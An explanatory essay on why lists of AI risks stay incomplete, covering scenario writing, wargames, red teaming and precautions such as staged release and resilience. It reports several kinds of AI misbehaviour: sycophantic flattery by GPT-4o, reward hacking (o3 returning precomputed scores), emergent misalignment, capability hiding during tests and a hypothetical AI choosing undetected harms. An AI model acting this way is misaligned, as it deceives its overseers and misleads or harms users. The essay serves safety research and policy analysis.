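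The stories need causal detail, including at least one point where somebody could have prevented the loss. That makes them useful for prevention as well as pricing. A story about a terrorist who uses AI to design a chemical weapon, for example, might show that a laboratory could have noticed the order for ingredients.

Separating writers from underwriters partly answers Levine. Someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story is badly placed to judge its probability, and a sceptical outsider can give it a very low one. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, though, their estimates will be exaggerated too. Carpenter and colleagues discuss that case and do not assume that more speculation always makes people calmer.

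To show what an analyst loses by skipping the exercise, they use a simple model from insurance. Let λ be the expected number of events of some imagined kind per year, and ξ the average loss from each, counted as a positive amount. The expected loss is then λξ a year. An analyst who does not speculate might still notice this risk by other means, with probability π. On average such an analyst counts only πλξ, so the error compared with the full estimate is

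πλξ − λξ = (π − 1)λξ.

Suppose underwriters expect an event once in fifty years, so λ is 0.02, and put the average loss at $50 billion. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year. If π is 0.4, the error is (0.4 − 1) × $1 billion, so the analyst understates the expected loss by $0.6 billion a year. With several kinds of event, the total error is the sum of the errors for each kind.

The formula compares two analysts and assumes that the one who speculates has the better estimate, which may not be true. If the event happens once in five hundred years, the true expected loss is $0.1 billion a year. The diligent analyst overstates it by $0.9 billion, while someone who had never thought of the event would be wrong by only $0.1 billion. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random error in the underwriters' loss estimates, but this makes the result less certain without shifting its average. They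 acknowledge that nobody can check an estimate against a catastrophe that has not happened.

Both estimates omit events that no one has imagined, so those events don't affect the difference between them. If such events cost $3 billion a year on average, the true total in the first example, leaving aside events already observed, is $4 billion, while the two analysts report $1 billion and $0.4 billion. Both estimates are far too low, and the $0.6 billion difference between them can't be used to work out by how much.

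Carpenter and colleagues warn in a footnote that an analyst who speculates may underestimate what remains unimagined because she knows she has speculated. An analyst who hasn't speculated might naively assume that a great deal remains unimagined. If she is right, her estimate of the total could be more accurate than the more diligent analyst's.

*Dark Speculation* proposes a process and models it mathematically, but its evidence that the full cycle would work for AI is still mostly an analogy with insurance. The paper says the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it.

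### Testers looking for harms nobody listed

AI developers already use a kind of opponent in red teaming, where testers attack a system to find out what harm it can do. Much of this work checks for a fixed set of harms, while open-ended red teaming looks for harms that nobody specified in advance. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. The players could choose their methods, but the organisers had already chosen the harm. Having a language model made little difference to the teams' plans, though this result applies only to the models of that time.

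Open-ended testing has one advantage over a crisis game, because it uses the real system instead of someone's imitation of it, and the output can surprise everyone in the room. However, Carpenter and colleagues point out that testers still choose the prompts and the test environment based on the hazards they have thought of. A system might also hide a capability during testing, and even a very inventive tester could then miss it.

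They also warn that a misaligned AI system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might learn from published scenarios which harmful actions people are prepared to detect and choose one that nobody has described. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. But secrecy makes it harder for separate groups to combine their lists, which is much of the reason for having separate groups.

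### When to stop looking

Opponents add little to the list if they think alike. Two teams from the same agency can disagree about every move and still share an assumption that neither thinks to question. Some of the MIT players wanted non-Americans on the teams after noticing how primitive some of their own assumptions about foreign reactions were. Scenario writers are liable to write dramatic stories, or ones close to those they already know. Carpenter and colleagues therefore recommend varied groups of writers, but accept that even a varied collection of scenarios will miss some events.

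Running more games does not turn their outcomes into probabilities. A result such as war in three games out of ten depends on who played, what the organisers told them and how they settled disputed moves. The MIT players thought organisers would need to standardise all of this and replay the same problem many times before researchers could treat the results statistically. Games standardised that much would probably produce fewer surprises.

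A planner also cannot easily tell when the list is long enough. Carpenter and colleagues derive a stopping rule under which the planner continues as long as the next round is worth more than the resources it takes. But the value of that round depends heavily on the next catastrophe that nobody has yet imagined, which the planner has to guess at. Several rounds with no new scenarios would be encouraging, but they could mean either that few possibilities are left or that the writers have run out of ideas. The Good-Turing estimate cannot show which, because scenarios are not random draws from the world.

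## Unforeseen AI failures and the arguments built on them

Writers on AI risk seem not to quote Schelling's remark, though many make the same point. Black and Darken (2024) do quote it, with small errors, in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*, but their subject is military planning. They complain that officers comparing plans mostly study their own side's moves and give little thought to how an enemy might react. They propose using software agents with their own goals, which may not share the habits of thought that officers have built up over decades. This is close to Schelling's purpose, except that a machine plays the opponent. But the agents learn by trial and error inside a simulation, so they can find only moves that the simulation allows.

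AI researchers also cite Schelling for ideas unrelated to the remark. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes language models playing out nuclear crises against each other, and compares their behaviour with the ideas about credible threats in his books of the 1960s. Gemini appealed most often to the advantage of seeming irrational, but its erratic play caused distrust and was less successful than Claude's.

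Avin and colleagues come closer to Schelling's remark. They justify their role-play game by saying that a single expert finds it too hard to think beyond "linear views of reality", but their review of the evidence for role-play does not mention Schelling. They give the Brexit vote, the election of Donald Trump and the attack on Pearl Harbor as possible examples of "unthinkable" outcomes. People had already thought of all three, since the first two were options on a ballot paper and the third was in the army's files.

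The forum post *Wargaming AGI Development* proposes adapting military games in which teams invest in future weapons, so that the teams invest in AI research instead. Its author expected the main benefit to be seeing how known factors interact. A commenter replied that nobody yet had a good grasp of what the factors were, so finding them had to come first.

### The same argument in AI safety research

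Toby Shevlane and colleagues gave an influential version of this argument in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Carpenter and colleagues quote two limits of such testing that the paper describes. Before release, developers cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave in a complex setting, where users may find new applications for it. Anticipating every plausible pathway to extreme harm is also difficult, especially when a highly capable model could find creative strategies.

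Carpenter and colleagues would replace "difficult" with "impossible". They contrast AI with medicines. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to look for it. With AI, some kinds of harm may be unfamiliar.

The problem Schelling described also affects people who test AI models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper on the work of Microsoft's red team, points out that safety benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm". A model with a new ability may therefore pass every benchmark and still be harmful. When language models seemed to be growing more persuasive, the team had to work out how someone might misuse that ability before it could build a test.

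*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a developer would need to show to argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. A red team lists strategies that users or the model could use to cause one, then designs tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry them out. The model must fail those tasks even after training on them. The red team must also be about as good at finding strategies as the users and the model. The paper concedes that this could be hard to justify, because the team is unlikely to think of every strategy.

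Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the point further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that a system smarter than its overseers will search among options they never look at, so they cannot check everything it considers. In one of Schelling's games, a planner who misses a move hears about it in the debrief and can play again. Yudkowsky thinks that with a sufficiently powerful system, people may not get another chance. He allows that they might solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but worries that they must succeed on what he calls the "first critical try".

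Sceptics ask how exactly an AI would cause a catastrophe. *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that writers say little about the specific scenarios that lead to one, and often rely on advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman manipulation, any of which may run into physical limits. Yudkowsky's argument offers a partial answer. A chess novice cannot name the move a grandmaster will beat him with, but he can safely predict that he will lose. But the novice knows that the grandmaster is playing against him and has a long record of winning. Someone who applies the comparison to AI needs separate reasons to think that the system will be an opponent and that it will be stronger by a similar margin.

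### From an incomplete list to a missing danger

It is easy to slide from the incompleteness of a list of risks to a call for halting AI development. The slide passes through four claims:

1. The author of a list of AI risks cannot certify that it is complete.
2. Some serious risk is missing from it.
3. The missing risk is large.
4. Developers should slow down or stop.

The claim about certification holds for any open-ended subject, since an author cannot check a list against dangers that have not occurred to him, but it does not hold for closed systems. For example, an engineer can list every combination of lights that a set of traffic signals can show and prove that none of them gives two crossing roads a green light at once. Nobody has a comparable list of what an AI system with an internet connection can do.

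The law has the same limit. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (Fry 2025, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*), but this duty doesn't cover what nobody can foresee. Fry also objects to calling every danger from AI a risk, because for some dangers nobody can calculate either the probability or the damage.

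We can judge whether something serious is missing by the track record of such lists. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer scientist, spent a couple of hours on a list, posted it as *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, and asked readers whether he had missed anything important. He had, and of the first four additions, three came from other people and one occurred to him after posting. Five more followed by August 2021, including the danger that AI persuasion tools might wreck a society's ability to reason together.

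The additions show that Dai's first list was incomplete, but other people had already thought of most of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had offered to maintain the list, admitted that he had made only one or two edits and never managed the thorough version he had planned, so the lack of entries after 2021 doesn't suggest that the list was complete.

Failures of real models are better evidence. Jan Betley and colleagues reported an odd one in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original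 model gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the further-trained model's rate was about 6 percent.

The effect all but vanished when Betley and colleagues altered the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore did not explain the change. The model had apparently learned something more general from supplying bad code to people who had not asked for it.

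Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising. As in Green's studies of role-play, however, the participants were shown the right answer. The survey therefore shows that experts thought the result unlikely, which is a little different from showing that it would never have occurred to them. The accidental discovery is probably better evidence that nobody was looking for the effect.

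On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users and agree with them to an absurd degree. It reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

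ChatGPT's flattery was a neglected contingency. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in five AI assistants in 2023, and OpenAI had people studying the problem. But the company said it had been slow to appreciate how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That change fits Shevlane and colleagues' warning about new uses better than the flattery does.

Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, is stronger evidence that AI failures can be foreseen. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed it at length in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Later that year, OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. Instead, it drove in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets while its boat caught fire, and scored higher than human players.

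Nine years later the evaluator METR reported the same behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). On one set of research tasks, OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts. In one case, it was told to write a fast program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed. Researchers had foreseen this kind of failure long before they could have described this instance.

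One of the three failures surprised the experts, and the other two were already in the literature. Three well-known cases cannot establish how often experts fail to foresee AI failures, because people remember surprises and forget the predictions that came true. The cases do support the claim that lists of AI failures are incomplete. They also suggest that a developer who worked properly through the existing lists would prevent a good deal of harm.

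### Whether AI finds what experts miss

Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI systems finding options that capable people overlook, which they now do in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check step by step. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Specialists had spent a long time searching the same area without finding it.

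Epoch AI, a research group, saw much less originality when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

The two results are compatible. A computer can check a formal proof, so a system can try many strange ideas and discard the ones that fail. Epoch graded its tasks by hand, so the models probably had no comparable way to test their ideas as they worked. If that explains the difference, overseers should expect unfamiliar moves first where a system can test its attempts quickly and easily, as it can when breaking into computers or exploiting a scoring program. A scheme that depends on how a government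 will react over several years gives much slower feedback. That is somewhat reassuring about such schemes for now, but it may not hold for later models.

### How large the missing risk might be

We can have good reason to think that a list has gaps without knowing what is missing. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated unforeseen risks separately in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival and long-term future. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. That total included a one in ten chance from AI that does not share human values and a one in thirty chance from unforeseen risks of human making, the same as he gave engineered pandemics.

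The figure for unforeseen risks is a judgement, and Ord warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put this one anywhere from about one in ninety to one in ten. There is some historical support for a figure that is more than trivial, since hardly anyone listing human-made threats to humanity in 1900 would have included nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. But the figure covers every technology, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk of unforeseen failures in AI.

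People estimating AI risk may also count unforeseen failures twice. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, has said he would advise governments that there is a 10 percent chance AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. *The Problem* quotes him and adds a later remark in which he put the threat above 50 percent. These overall figures presumably already include catastrophes Hinton could not describe, so anyone who adds a further allowance for unknown dangers has to show that he left them out.

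### Whether to slow down

Arguments for a halt do not usually rest on unforeseen risks alone. *The Problem*, for example, calls for an aggressive policy response on the grounds that building superintelligent systems with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. That claim may be mistaken, but it concerns a danger already identified, so critics have to address it directly and cannot answer it by pointing out that nobody can foresee the future.

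The economist Tyler Cowen drew the opposite conclusion from unpredictability. In a 2023 essay he wrote that nobody could foresee where AI would lead, just as people at the time could not foresee the effects of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing what will happen is no reason to think things will be fine. He put the existential risk from AI at 33 percent, but said the argument would be bad even if AI turned out to be the best thing that ever happened.

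Alexander is right about that, but his objection works against pessimists too. No one can list the benefits of AI that would never occur to them, or the safeguards, or the ways in which delay could do harm. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported one pleasant surprise in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the good behaviour of a model with emergent misalignment. Anyone who counts unlisted dangers as a reason to stop must also count unlisted benefits as a reason to continue, and Schelling's remark gives no way to weigh the two.

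The usual reply is that some harms are permanent, while a delayed benefit still arrives. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this logic in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land. Suppose releasing a system is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is not, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is not. Releasing it now is worth, on average, 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Suppose also that waiting a year loses 10 in value but lets the developer find out whether the system is safe and release it only if it is. Waiting is worth, on average, 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85.

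If the developer could instead withdraw an unsafe system after it had done 50 units of damage, immediate release would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5, and waiting would be the worse choice. Waiting is also worse if the developer learns nothing during the year, because it loses 10 units and faces the same risk. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to delay when the developer can learn something by waiting. Schelling's remark does not supply the 5 percent probability that the system is unsafe, so that estimate has to come from another source.

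Delay also does permanent harm. If a cure that an AI system would have helped to find next year arrives a decade late, it does nothing for the people who died of the disease in the meantime. A careful company that waits may also leave development to a careless one. These harms may be much smaller than the danger of going ahead, but someone has to estimate them.

### Precautions that need no complete list

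Developers can limit some kinds of damage without knowing what will cause it. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages during 2019, starting with a small version and publishing the largest nine months later, so that it could watch for misuse. This method works only if developers notice problems while they are still small. OpenAI also tested the flattering version of GPT-4o in a limited release, but the results were reassuring because OpenAI was measuring whether users liked the model.

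Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought to list. Fry notes that under the EU's AI Act, providers and users of high-risk systems must report serious incidents and malfunctions after a product goes on sale, and that a substantial change to the system triggers a new assessment. She favours rules that respond to events and draw on several instruments. But reporting comes too late to protect the first victims, and it cannot help if a failure leaves nobody able to report it.

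In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety work should cover a system's whole life, from the first design decisions until it goes out of use. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of choices its engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. Some design choices protect against causes of failure that nobody has identified. For example, a bridge that can carry several times its expected load will survive an unexpected crowd as well as an unexpectedly heavy lorry.

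Anthropic borrowed the idea of a margin in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). The company planned to test for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold, and to set its warning level so that a model reaching it would still need about six times more effective computing power to become dangerous. But this margin helps only if danger grows with computing power, and only for the abilities that Anthropic tests.

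A commenter on Dai's list suggested looking for simple measures that deal with several entries at once, since those are more likely to work against problems that nobody has listed. He compared having a separate fix for each entry to fitting a statistical model too closely to its data. His example of a simple measure was a system that inspects code for harmful effects before running it. Another commenter objected that a thorough enough inspection might be as dangerous as running the code.

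People outside the AI companies can take precautions too. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital with paper forms and a generator can keep treating patients through a cyberattack, a faulty software update or a power cut, even if it didn't predict which would happen.

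Resilience also has limits. *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (2018) accepts that people can adopt strategies that benefit from shocks they cannot describe, but concludes that some events with large consequences will still have outcomes nobody could know beforehand. The hospital's paper forms would not help if the AI system stayed online and gave doctors subtly wrong advice.
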